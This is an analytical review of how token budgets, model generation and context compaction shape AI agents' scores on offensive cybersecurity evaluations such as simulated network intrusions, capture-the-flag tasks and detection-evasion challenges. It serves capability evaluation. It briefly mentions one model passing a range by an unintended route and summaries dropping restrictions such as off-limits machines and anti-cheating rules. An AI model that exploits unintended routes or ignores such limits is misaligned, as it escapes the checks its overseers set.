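Sol's scaffold could also have made a large difference. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports tests of Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI compared a scaffold that dropped the oldest part of the history with one that kept the model's reasoning and compacted the context. With compaction on, Sol retained more of what it had learned about each game and scored higher with fewer output tokens. Puzzle games differ greatly from network security, but both require an agent to remember what it found earlier. A scaffold that discarded old findings would have handicapped Sol on a range that takes many hours.

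Neither possibility means that Sol failed because of its budget. But until both are ruled out, the clean evidence at equal budgets is still the comparison on The Last Ones, where AISI states the cap for each model.

### A check from single-target challenges

Working with OpenAI, Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three of its own test suites. Two of the suites consist mostly of single targets, so their results should show whether the newer model was better at individual security tasks.

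Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found the largest gain on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real, current software and hardware and are grouped by predicted difficulty. Irregular gives the agent an objective but does not plant a weakness or set a route. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
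| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty are a poor guide for that model. The gain is still clear at every level below elite. GPT-6 Astra also found several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, some in widely used software. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

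Irregular does not state its token budgets, so budget differences could explain some of the gain. But it reports that successful runs cost substantially less with GPT-6 Astra than with Sol at the same price per token, so the newer model did not succeed by using more tokens. A lower cap for Sol could still have cut off some of its attempts, but it is unlikely to explain why Sol's successful runs cost more.

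The results on Atomic Challenges, a set of 22 short, well-scoped tasks, were much closer. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, against 94 per cent for Sol, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, against 85 per cent. On evading detection, the rates were 52 and 51 per cent. Sol's scores in the first two categories left little room for improvement, so the small gains there are weak evidence of how much better GPT-6 Astra is at harder work. The evasion result is more informative because Sol failed about half the time, which left the newer model plenty of room to improve. It suggests that better evasion did not explain the gap between the two models on Zero Energy, even though that network ran automated protection.

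CyScenarioBench, the third suite, tests multi-stage operations. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59 per cent on it and Sol averaged 27 per cent. Astra, the newer model, succeeded at least once on 9 of 10 long scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

Near-level scores on short tasks and a doubled score on long ones do not prove that GPT-6 Astra mainly got better at long runs, because small gains at each step compound over a long task. A model that completes each of eight steps 85 per cent of the time finishes 27 per cent of its runs, and one that completes each step 94 per cent of the time finishes 61 per cent. The 27 and 61 per cent figures are close to the two models' scores on CyScenarioBench, so a modest gain at each step would have been enough to double the score. This is only an illustration, since the scenarios vary and the Atomic Challenges are not their steps. CyScenarioBench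 also tests planning, adaptation and recovery from failed steps, and an improvement in those abilities could equally have doubled the score.

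## The view that using a long run is itself a model skill

A third view is that tokens and ability multiply each other's effects, whereas the budget view and the skill view treat them as separate causes whose effects add up. On this view, extra tokens help a better model more, so a new model and a larger budget together produce a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. If so, the gain cannot be divided uniquely between model and budget. AISI and Irregular found that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model, which fits this view.

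AISI found that scores follow a straight line on a logarithmic token axis, *s* = *a* + *b* log₂ *x*, where *s* is the score, *x* is the token budget and *b* is the number of points gained per doubling. If newer models differ only in needing a quarter as many tokens for the same work, their line sits 2*b* points above the old one at every budget. If they have a larger *b*, the gap widens as the budget grows. METR (2026) draws a similar distinction in a review of ways to measure agents, and sees some reason to believe that new models gain disproportionately at high spending, where they reach scores that an earlier model would almost never have reached at any price.

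### AISI's study of seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on security tasks, though their main experiment used five benchmarks outside security. It tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The six models had the same scaffold, prompts and token caps, and the caps counted everything a model read and wrote, including its reasoning.

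| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Models | Token cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 86 | 6 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 6 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | 12 | 6 | 10 million |
| HealthBench | Medical answers | 100 | 6 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 100 | 6 | 5 million |
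| AISI capture-the-flag tasks | Single security challenges | 71 | 10 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | A simulated network intrusion | 1 | 5 | 100 million |

Every run used compaction, and agents could submit up to 999 answers in each. In half of the runs, the agent learned after each submission only that its answer had been saved, and in the other half it learned whether the answer was correct. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition. On the five benchmarks outside security, being able to resubmit raised scores over the first answer by 6 points (FrontierMath) to 17 points (Humanity's Last Exam).

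The security data came from earlier AISI tests that McFadyen and colleagues did not repeat. Those tests had a similar set-up and covered ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). The study leaves these data out of its comparisons of feedback conditions and of long and short runs because the earlier tests did not use its controlled design.

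### Curves that steepen with each generation

The finding that all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks is weaker than it sounds, because a slope of one point per tenfold increase in tokens counts as rising. Each model had 355 runs (71 tasks with five runs each), so if two of them succeed between 25 and 50 million tokens, the curve gains 0.56 points and its slope is 1.9. On The Last Ones, where the score is the share of the 32 steps completed, one extra step in one run after 50 million tokens is enough to count as rising. Even so, the oldest and newest of the five models levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 near the start of the token range and Mythos Preview near the end.

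The steepness of the curves is better evidence. McFadyen and colleagues measured each curve's slope from where the model first passed a 5 per cent success rate to where the curve flattened or reached the cap. They calculated Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 if the newer model of every pair has the steeper slope and −1 if the older one always does. On the capture-the-flag tasks τ was 0.94, so the newer model had the steeper slope in nearly every pair. It was 0.60 on both TerminalBench and FrontierMath. On SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench it was between −0.07 and 0.20, so newer models showed little or no tendency to gain more from extra tokens.

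AISI found the same pattern in its time horizons. For models released in the year to July 2026, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper with a 50-million-token budget than with 2.5 million. The two trends would be equally steep if the larger budget multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor. With the larger budget, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14 hours is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes an expert about 12 hours.

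The improvement is also uneven. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite. The average curve can rise and steepen from one generation to the next even when the newer model is worse on many tasks.

### Two figures for software tasks

AISI reported in July that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. This seems to conflict with the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points that McFadyen and colleagues found on the same benchmarks.

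The main reason is that the figures start from different budgets. AISI's range covers more than three doublings. McFadyen and colleagues started measuring at 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench, which is near the top of AISI's range, and at 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, which is above it.

The units probably differ as well. AISI also reports a gain of about 22 per cent for mathematics and academic questions. McFadyen and colleagues measured an average gain of about 12 points on FrontierMath from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam over a range that began at only 64,000 tokens. If AISI used the same data, its 22 per cent must be a relative gain. The 25 per cent would then also be relative, a rise of about 13 points from a score of roughly 53 per cent to roughly 66.

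Software agents gain a lot from the first several million tokens and little after that. Security agents were still gaining at 50 million, so a token cap that is adequate for software can be too low for intrusion tests.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

McFadyen and colleagues also separated the newer models' gains on the capture-the-flag tasks into reach, reliability and efficiency. A model reaches a task if at least two of its five runs solve it. Reliability is the share of runs that solve a task the model reaches, and efficiency is the number of output tokens its successful runs typically use on such a task.

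For each measure, they fitted a regression on release date, task difficulty and their interaction. They scaled release dates from 0 for the oldest model to 1 for the newest, so each coefficient gives the fitted change over the year from o3 to Mythos Preview. The last column of the table shows the interaction term applied to a task whose typical success rate is 30 points below average.

| Measure | Coefficient | Fitted change on an average task | Fitted change on a harder task |
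|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | +0.488 | 49 points more likely to reach the task | 72 points |
| Reliability | +0.218 | 22 points more of the runs succeed | 51 points |
| Efficiency (log₁₀ of output tokens) | −0.599 | About a quarter of the tokens | Unclear |

The changes in reach, reliability and efficiency are all far larger than chance would explain. The gains in reach and reliability are concentrated on the harder tasks, as one would expect if the models had become better at the work itself. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress across all six benchmarks came mainly from reach and reliability. Efficiency matters more in security than this overall conclusion suggests, because the security benchmark had the largest token saving of the six.

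The saving is less certain than the table suggests. Each model's efficiency is measured only on the tasks it reaches, and newer models reach harder tasks that may need more tokens. On the 27 tasks that all ten models reached, the newest model used about 40 per cent of the oldest model's tokens, compared with a quarter in the main analysis. The measure also excludes the tokens a model reads, which make up nearly all the tokens counted in a total budget. The study's appendix describes the interaction with task difficulty as a larger saving on easier tasks, but the sign in its formula implies a larger saving on harder ones. The 27 shared tasks cannot settle this because they were all equally easy.

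Which tasks a model can complete, and how reliably, depends on the token cap. Suppose an older model needs 120 million tokens for a task and a newer one needs 30 million. Under a cap of 50 million, only the newer model can complete the task, although the two differ only in efficiency. Under a cap of 200 million, both could.

Greater reliability can also raise measured reach. A model that solves a task in 20 per cent of its runs has a 26 per cent chance of solving it at least twice in five runs, and one that solves it in half of its runs has an 81 per cent chance. An evaluator would often credit the second model with a new task when it was only more consistent. The 49-point rise in reach is therefore good evidence that newer models are better within a budget of 50 million tokens, but it does not show how many of the newly reached tasks were impossible for the older models.

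Folkerts and colleagues, whom METR quotes, also attribute gains on the cyber ranges to both better efficiency and deeper specialist ability. They infer better efficiency from newer models' steeper early progress, and deeper specialist ability from whether a model levels off or keeps progressing.

### Whether long-run ability is separate from security skill

A steeper curve could come from newer models being better at individual steps, so it does not prove that they have a separate skill at long runs. In the simplified 32-step range, raising the cap from 32 to 36 tries adds 13 percentage points to the chance of finishing for a model with an 80 per cent success rate per step, and 68 points for one with a 90 per cent rate. Both models retry equally well, so the difference comes only from their success rates per step. With a cap of 48, the weaker model catches up. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks,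 the older models had not caught up by 50 million tokens, but skill at individual steps could explain this too if some steps were impossible for them.

Models that start out level and then diverge would be better evidence of a separate ability. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks outside security. On formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored similarly early on, then diverged as the runs continued. A model's early score and its later growth were also associated with different abilities on other benchmarks. In systems and software engineering, for example, scores on coding and tool use tracked the final result more closely, while scores on scientific reasoning tracked whether a model kept improving.

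Zheng and colleagues then predicted each model's later scores from its early ones. When they assumed no further gain after the early part of the run, their predictions were off by an average of 3.1 points. Fitting a separate curve to each model's early progress cut the error to 2.5, and combining the early scores with the models' results on 29 other benchmarks cut it to 2.3. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that a model's other abilities partly predict how much it will gain from a longer run.

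The correlations are based on only four or five models per category, too few to say which abilities matter. They also measure progress against running time or the share of a budget used, so a model that generates text faster may appear to gain more from a long run.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 between the first and last intervals, while the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83 to 48 per cent. A small group of models produced most of the late gains on each task, as one would expect if gains from long runs depend on a skill that varies between models.

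### One long run against several short ones

Comparing one long run with several short runs on the same total budget tests long-run ability more directly. Each short run starts with the same security skill but none of the findings from earlier runs. If the long run does no better than the short ones, the model has gained nothing from what it learned along the way.

McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison by reusing their existing runs. To estimate ten runs on a total budget of 10 million tokens, they counted only successes within the first million tokens of each run. At each benchmark's cap, ten short runs beat one long run on average on every benchmark. The advantage was 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, which need no persistent environment. It was smaller on TerminalBench, and only about 3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, where the agent builds on its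 earlier work.

The advantage of restarts shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks, with τ between −0.33 and −0.73. This fits the idea that newer models make better use of a long run, but part of the decline may be a ceiling effect, since a model that already solves 90 per cent of tasks in one run can gain at most 10 points from restarts. A ceiling cannot explain why some of the newest models (three on FrontierMath and Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench) did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. However, FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so a few of them could have decided that result.

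None of this covered the security tests, but finishing The Last Ones has always taken 30 million tokens, so ten runs of 10 million tokens each would all have fallen well short.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains why several short runs can't replace a long one. Successful runs on the same task tend to use similar numbers of tokens. If a task nearly always takes about 20 million tokens, one run of 50 million will usually solve it, while ten runs of 5 million almost never will. The two approaches would be equally likely to succeed if the model had a constant chance of success with every token. Average success across tasks rises smoothly with the token budget because the success rate on each task rises sharply at a different budget.

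They also found that new models solve new tasks, and that these are hard to predict from older models' results. But 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, so part of the improvement is visible without a large budget.

#### Where long runs stop paying

Later work outside security suggests that agents can make use of a long run, but only to a limited extent. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) tested four agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on 14 open-ended problems in programming and machine learning. Each agent had five runs per problem with a budget of 100 million tokens, and every attempted solution received a score.

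Liu and colleagues compared the agents' progress with independent restarts using Elo ratings, which score competitors from head-to-head results. The best of ten independent attempts beats a single attempt ten times out of eleven, and odds of ten to one correspond to 400 Elo points. Restarts therefore gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the task. Several agents gained faster than this at small budgets, so they were learning from their own earlier work. By the largest budgets, all four agents were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase across the pooled problems.

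In a shape-packing puzzle, the researchers used the point where an agent drops below the restart rate to choose the length of each run. Splitting 100 million tokens across three runs beat one long run by 264 Elo points and ten short runs by 355, equivalent to winning about 82 and 89 per cent of head-to-head contests. In a programming contest, the agents levelled off within their multi-day runs, while the ten best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them.

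*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) also reports that agents improve faster than repeated sampling at first but later do worse than it. In one run, the agents repeatedly declared their solution optimal and waited, even after restarts and prompts to continue, so more tokens would not have helped them in that state.

How long a run remains useful also depends on the model. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark for optimising AI infrastructure, compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter ones using the same number of GPU hours in total. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with the short runs on three. An evaluator's choice between one long run and four short ones would have favoured one model over the other.

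On these problems, the agents could submit a usable solution early and improve it, and a restart could quickly produce another. In a network intrusion range, a restart loses every completed step, so a long run should stay worthwhile for longer. Nobody has published the same comparison for a range, so how much longer is unknown.

### Why the credit has no unique split

An invented example shows how the interaction between model and token budget affects any attempt to divide the credit between them. An older model scores 10 per cent on a small budget and 15 per cent on a large one. A newer model scores 25 per cent on the small budget and 60 per cent on the large one.

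| | Small budget | Large budget | Gain from the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Newer model | 25% | 60% | 35 points |
| Gain from the newer model | 15 points | 45 points | |

An evaluator who tested the older model on the small budget one year and the newer model on the large budget the next would see a gain of 50 points. If we change the budget first, the larger budget adds 5 points and the newer model adds the other 45, so budget explains 10 per cent of the gain. If we change the model first, the newer model adds 15 points and the larger budget adds 35, so budget explains 70 per cent. Both calculations are correct and use the same four scores.

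Averaging over the two orders attributes 20 of the 50 points, or 40 per cent, to the larger budget and 60 per cent to the new model. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who produced it. It treats both orders equally and its shares always add up to the whole, but the split is a convention. It does not show that 30 of the 50 points appeared only when the new model and the larger budget were combined.

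The budget's share of the gain also depends on the scale. The score rose sixfold, and if we measure that rise on a logarithmic scale, the budget explains 23 per cent of it when counted first, 49 per cent when counted last and 36 per cent on average. If the newer model had scored 30 per cent on the large budget, the larger budget would have added 5 points to each model's score, and the order would not have mattered on the original percentage-point scale.

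The older model's small-budget score understated what it could do on the large budget by 5 points, and a small cap would understate the newer model's ability by 35 points. Evaluators can measure both gaps by testing each model on both budgets, without deciding how much of the overall gain came from the model and how much from the budget. For AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, they could read all four scores from the capability curves.

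## What context compaction added

AISI and Irregular introduced compaction and larger budgets together, and McFadyen and colleagues used compaction in every run, so neither study shows what compaction added by itself. OpenAI makes the most direct claim about its effect in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety document for a coding model released that November. The company names better handling of long tasks as a primary cause of the model's improvement on security tests.

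### OpenAI's case

OpenAI argues that most security challenges require exploring many paths, and that the commands an agent runs can produce long logs that fill its context window. By a rough calculation, if one command in ten returned 10,000 tokens rather than 700, the hypothetical agent described earlier would fill a 200,000-token window in about 100 turns instead of 190. An agent rarely needs most of a long log again, so a summary could omit most of it with little loss.

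OpenAI let Codex-Max use up to 10 context windows in the security tests. The company reports better results than for earlier models on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks and on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real flaws in web applications, and credits both gains to the model's ability to work across windows. The capture-the-flag result is more informative about compaction because OpenAI counts a task as solved if the model succeeds within 12 attempts. A model that cannot compact still gets many fresh starts, so if compaction raised this score, it provided a benefit that restarts do not.

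OpenAI also ran the model on its own cyber ranges, with 16 attempts at each scenario. The table shows how many scenarios each model passed.

| Scenarios | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four older ones | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Four new ones | No result | No result | No result | 2, plus 1 partly |

Codex-Max passed six scenarios, partly passed one and failed one. A ninth scenario has no result for any model. Only the four older scenarios allow a comparison with the three earlier models. Codex-Max passed two of those four that all three earlier models had failed.

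The scenario that Codex-Max failed combines the tasks of two others that it passed, but over a less stable connection. Even with ten context windows, the model did not link the two parts in any of 16 attempts.

The scoring also exaggerates small differences, because one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass. A model that succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts will pass a scenario about 15 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds in 10 per cent will pass 81 per cent of the time. A model can therefore pass scenarios that earlier models failed while still failing most of its attempts.

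### What outside testers found

Irregular ran the only outside test made up entirely of security tasks. According to OpenAI, Codex-Max solved 17 of Irregular's 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and 1. Codex-Max averaged 37 per cent on simulated network attacks, 41 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, and 43 per cent on evading detection. Irregular judged Codex-Max's abilities similar to GPT-5's or slightly lower. A difference of three challenges in 41 could easily be chance, but the test did not show the large gain that OpenAI reported. Irregular had the scaffold needed for compaction but not enough time to experiment with it extensively, so it did not make full use of it.

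METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, with some cybersecurity. OpenAI reports in its card that METR tried compaction and did not find the model significantly better than with its usual scaffold. But in METR's own report, both OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple scaffold with automatic compaction seemed to do worse than METR's default. With Codex, METR put the model's 50 per cent time horizon at under an hour, compared with about 2 hours 40 minutes in the main test. METR could not run the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, and it had spent much less effort refining the compaction scaffold than its default one.

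Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, repeated its tests with compaction in cases where at least one original run had exceeded 100,000 tokens. Performance on these tests, which were not security tasks, improved slightly overall but fell in some settings.

### Why these results leave the question open

Irregular's result could support OpenAI's, although the two appear to conflict. If Codex-Max had about the same security skill as GPT-5 and gained mainly from working across several context windows, it would score like GPT-5 in a test without full compaction and much better in a test with ten windows, which is the pattern the two companies found. However, they used different tasks, and Codex-Max may have been better at OpenAI's. OpenAI published no run of Codex-Max with compaction off, and Irregular did not repeat its tests with compaction in full use.

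Compaction was also not the only difference between Codex-Max and the earlier models in OpenAI's comparison. Codex-Max had new training, and ten windows allow roughly ten times as many turns as one. If the earlier models stopped when their first window filled, the comparison mixes the effects of compaction and a much longer run. The coding results in OpenAI's launch announcement have a similar problem. Codex-Max scored 58.1 per cent on TerminalBench, compared with 52.8 for GPT-5.1-Codex, but it ran at a higher reasoning setting as well as with compaction.

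METR and Apollo compared the same model under different memory arrangements, but their results are weak evidence about long security runs. METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens on its tasks, so compaction had little room to help. METR later found that commercial scaffolds made no significant difference on its software tasks. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7 per cent of statistical resamples, and with GPT-5, Codex beat METR's more elaborate scaffold in 14.5 per cent.

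OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the Codex-Max results, recommended continuing to ensure that third-party tests bring out enough of a model's ability. OpenAI notes that its ranges contain fewer distracting details than a real network. If OpenAI's reasoning about logs is right, the extra detail in a real network would fill the context window sooner, and compaction would matter more than it did in the tests.

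### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would keep the model, tasks, tools and total token budget the same and change only what happens when the context window fills. Some runs would stop, some would restart from scratch with the remaining tokens, and some would compact the history and continue. Comparing the runs that compact with those that stop would measure the full benefit of compaction, and comparing them with the restarts would show how much of that benefit comes from retaining earlier work.

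With models that have million-token windows, an evaluator can also compare compacted runs with runs that keep their full history. Compaction can help these models even if the window never fills. Under a 50-million-token cap, the hypothetical agent would last about 300 turns with its full history and 667 with compaction. The evaluator should therefore report turns as well as tokens, to separate the benefit of using fewer tokens per turn from the benefit of a clearer context.

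Testing compaction on both an older and a recent model would show whether the gain depends on an ability that only newer models have. If compaction helped both equally, better scaffolds would have revealed part of the improvement earlier. If it helped only the recent model, that would mean newer models have learned to work well from a summary.

Detecting a large difference takes about 40 runs per arrangement. At the $85 AISI paid for a full-length run on The Last Ones, testing three arrangements would cost at most about $10,000 per model.

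An evaluator could also measure how much each summary hurts the agent's performance. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports a test of this in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The researchers restored the same state at 590 points where an agent had compacted its context, then let the agent continue from either the raw history or the summary. With the summary, the agent had 0.108 more blocked or failed first actions per compaction, or about one extra for every nine. The effect persisted through all five actions they tracked.

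The hypothetical agent compacts about once every 110 turns, so even five wasted actions after each compaction would use less than 5 per cent of its turns. The larger danger is that a fact lost in compaction matters a hundred turns later, which a five-action test cannot detect. Running the same test on a cyber range would require saving and restoring the whole simulated network.

### Later Codex models

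Further improvements to compaction had mixed results, which suggests it was not the main source of progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2-Codex, released a month after Codex-Max with further improvements on long tasks through compaction. OpenAI attributed the model's record capture-the-flag score "in part" to compaction, but on the cyber ranges the model passed one scenario fewer than Codex-Max.

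OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) added four scenarios in February. The table separates these from the eleven that OpenAI had used in December.

| Model | Passed, older 11 scenarios | Passed, 4 added scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 | No result |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 |

The drop from nine to eight is too small to show that GPT-5.2-Codex was worse. A model that succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts still fails a scenario 19 per cent of the time under the 16-attempt rule. One of GPT-5.2-Codex's eight passes also used an unintended route, which OpenAI closed before testing GPT-5.3-Codex.

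GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, four more than GPT-5.2-Codex. Both models used compaction, so having compaction cannot explain the difference. Greater skill at short puzzles probably isn't the whole explanation either, because GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor on capture-the-flag tasks. However, scores on those tasks may be close to the maximum.

OpenAI's review of individual runs points to two kinds of improvement. The first is better security skill at a single step. GPT-5.3-Codex worked out for itself a technical detail that earlier models had needed from the testers to solve one of the added scenarios. The second is better control and recovery over long runs. OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex's success on the combined scenario, which Codex-Max had failed, as a sign of this. It describes the ideas in that scenario as fairly simple but says that solving it takes sustained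 coordination and a lot of trial and error over an unreliable connection.

Irregular tested all three Codex models, but with a different set-up each time. The percentages are average success rates.

| Model | Irregular's set-up | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Compaction not fully used | 37% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, first test | Automatic compaction, medium and hard challenges only | 79% | 80% | 49% |
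| GPT-5.2-Codex, second test | Re-run for comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex | 68% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Compaction every 100,000 tokens, web search on | 86% | 72% | 53% |

Scores on Irregular's network attack challenges rose from 37 per cent for Codex-Max to 79 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex, even though Irregular left out the easy challenges. This is the best hint in Irregular's data that compaction matters a great deal. But the model changed along with the compaction, and Irregular used only a subset of its suite.

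GPT-5.2-Codex's scores on network attacks differ by 11 points between its two tests, more than the 7-point gap between its first score and GPT-5.3-Codex's. At least some of the comparison runs used Irregular's scaffold, while GPT-5.3-Codex ran in OpenAI's. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model, scored 100 per cent in the same comparison, higher than both models that OpenAI had specialised for long coding work.

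Compaction was also not enough for Irregular's longest tests. Neither GPT-5.2-Codex nor GPT-5.3-Codex solved any challenge in CyScenarioBench, a suite of multi-stage operations. GPT-5.6 Sol later averaged 27 per cent on the same suite.

### Security studies that vary only the memory

Two studies from outside the large AI companies changed how an agent handled its history while keeping the model fixed. *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an open security model called OpenAegis and tested it on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws. The agent receives a program's code and a description of a flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Every run used the same scaffold and had a one-hour limit.

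| Handling of history | Success, all tasks | Success, long tasks | Runs that exhausted the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history kept | 52.1% | 40.2% | 18.7% |
| Simple truncation | 45.6% | 36.8% | 24.5% |
| Compaction when the window is 90% full | 58.1% | 48.7% | 7.0% |

Compaction added 6 points overall and 8.5 points on long tasks, which would fit with it mainly helping runs that would otherwise fill their context window. Oddly, more runs ran out of context with truncation, which should free up space, than when everything was kept.

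The gain also depends on the compaction threshold. When Yang and colleagues compacted the context when it was 80 per cent full instead of 90, success fell to 54.5 per cent, only 2.4 points higher than with the full history. The 6-point gain is probably a slight overestimate, because they report the best of three thresholds.

Training added 28.5 percentage points, nearly five times as much as compaction. OpenAegis started from the open model Qwen 3.5, which solved 29.6 per cent of the tasks in the same scaffold. However, the training examples used the same form of compaction as the tests, so part of the gain from training may come from learning to work with these summaries, and a model without that training might gain less from them.

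In *Context Relay for Long-Running Penetration-Testing Agents*, Vangeli, Brynielsson and colleagues tested a version of compaction in which an agent hands a structured report to a fresh copy of itself. They ran GPT-5.1 Codex mini on 11 challenges, each with a single target machine, twice with handovers and twice without. The agent solved four challenges in each run with handovers and three in each run without, a difference that could easily be chance. Across its two runs, each version solved five distinct challenges in total.

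Handovers had a clearer effect on cost, cutting the average per challenge from $1.02 to $0.69, mostly by making failed attempts cheaper. Successful attempts cost more, $0.37 instead of $0.27, and took about 20 more turns. Vangeli and colleagues attribute the extra turns to lost information, since each new copy has to reorient itself before it can make progress.

This experiment tested the effect of a shorter context rather than of continuing past a full window. The model's window holds 400,000 tokens, but handovers happened at 30,000 tokens or whenever the agent chose. Vangeli and colleagues set the threshold low so that handovers would occur on every challenge, and they say this may have triggered handovers too early.

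The two studies suggest that compaction gives a modest gain on security tasks where some runs fill the context window. Compaction might help more on a range, where an intrusion through a network of 20 machines is much longer than a CyberGym task or a single-machine challenge, and a run that stops partway loses all the steps it has completed.

### What summaries lose, and the alternatives

Researchers have studied compaction in more detail outside security. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran four models in one scaffold on three kinds of long task: replicating research papers, rebuilding programs and training small language models. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same throughout, so neither longer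 histories nor more frequent summaries measurably hurt their results.

Compaction hurt GPT-5.3-Codex the most. On the research papers, it scored 0.38 out of 1 when it compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it compacted at 260,000 or later. Its scores began to fall after about eight compactions in a run. The evidence is thin, with three papers and two runs of each at every setting, but the result is surprising because OpenAI developed this line of models for compaction. The scaffold wrote plain summaries instead of using OpenAI's own compaction service, which may account for some of the loss.

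Irregular made GPT-5.3-Codex compact its context every 100,000 tokens, more often than in any of these tests. If the weakness carries over to security tasks, Irregular's scores understate the model's ability, although it used OpenAI's scaffold.

No alternative that Salle and colleagues tried did better than a plain summary. Saving the full history to a file, so the agent could look up anything the summary left out, made no difference to Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 on the research papers and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. Having a smaller model write the summaries did not lower Opus 4.6's score but cut GPT-5.4's from 0.59 to 0.43. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a compaction method that works for one model will suit another.

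Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are an easy test of compaction because the goal never changes and the agent's work stays on disk, where the agent can reread it. This is only partly true of a cyber range, where a detail from a command's output may survive only in the summary. The agent can usually rerun the command in a range without defenders, but doing so on a monitored network would risk detection.

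Summaries are worst at preserving restrictions. When the agents rebuilt programs, the task prompt contained three rules against cheating. On average, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped 37 per cent of users' instructions about what to leave alone but only 6 per cent of their requirements for what to build. Intrusion tests usually have similar restrictions, such as which machines are off limits. AISI's Inspect software keeps the original task in the prompt, which should protect such rules, whereas the scaffold in this study replaced the task prompt along with everything else.

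*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) formally describes how such losses build up. If one summary cannot preserve an answer, a series of summaries cannot either. This limit applies only to information in the prompt, since an agent can still examine the network again.

Compaction can make weaker agents worse. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, reports that among agents that tended to stop early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11 to 23 per cent with compaction. A weak model on a security task may therefore use the extra room to repeat itself. For the Chinese model GLM, the gain was 7.1 points on tasks where the history had overflowed its window and 0.9 points elsewhere, though the difference was not statistically significant. Compaction also multiplied the number of model calls by 1.7 to 3.1, and the rewritten prompts could not reuse cached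 computation.

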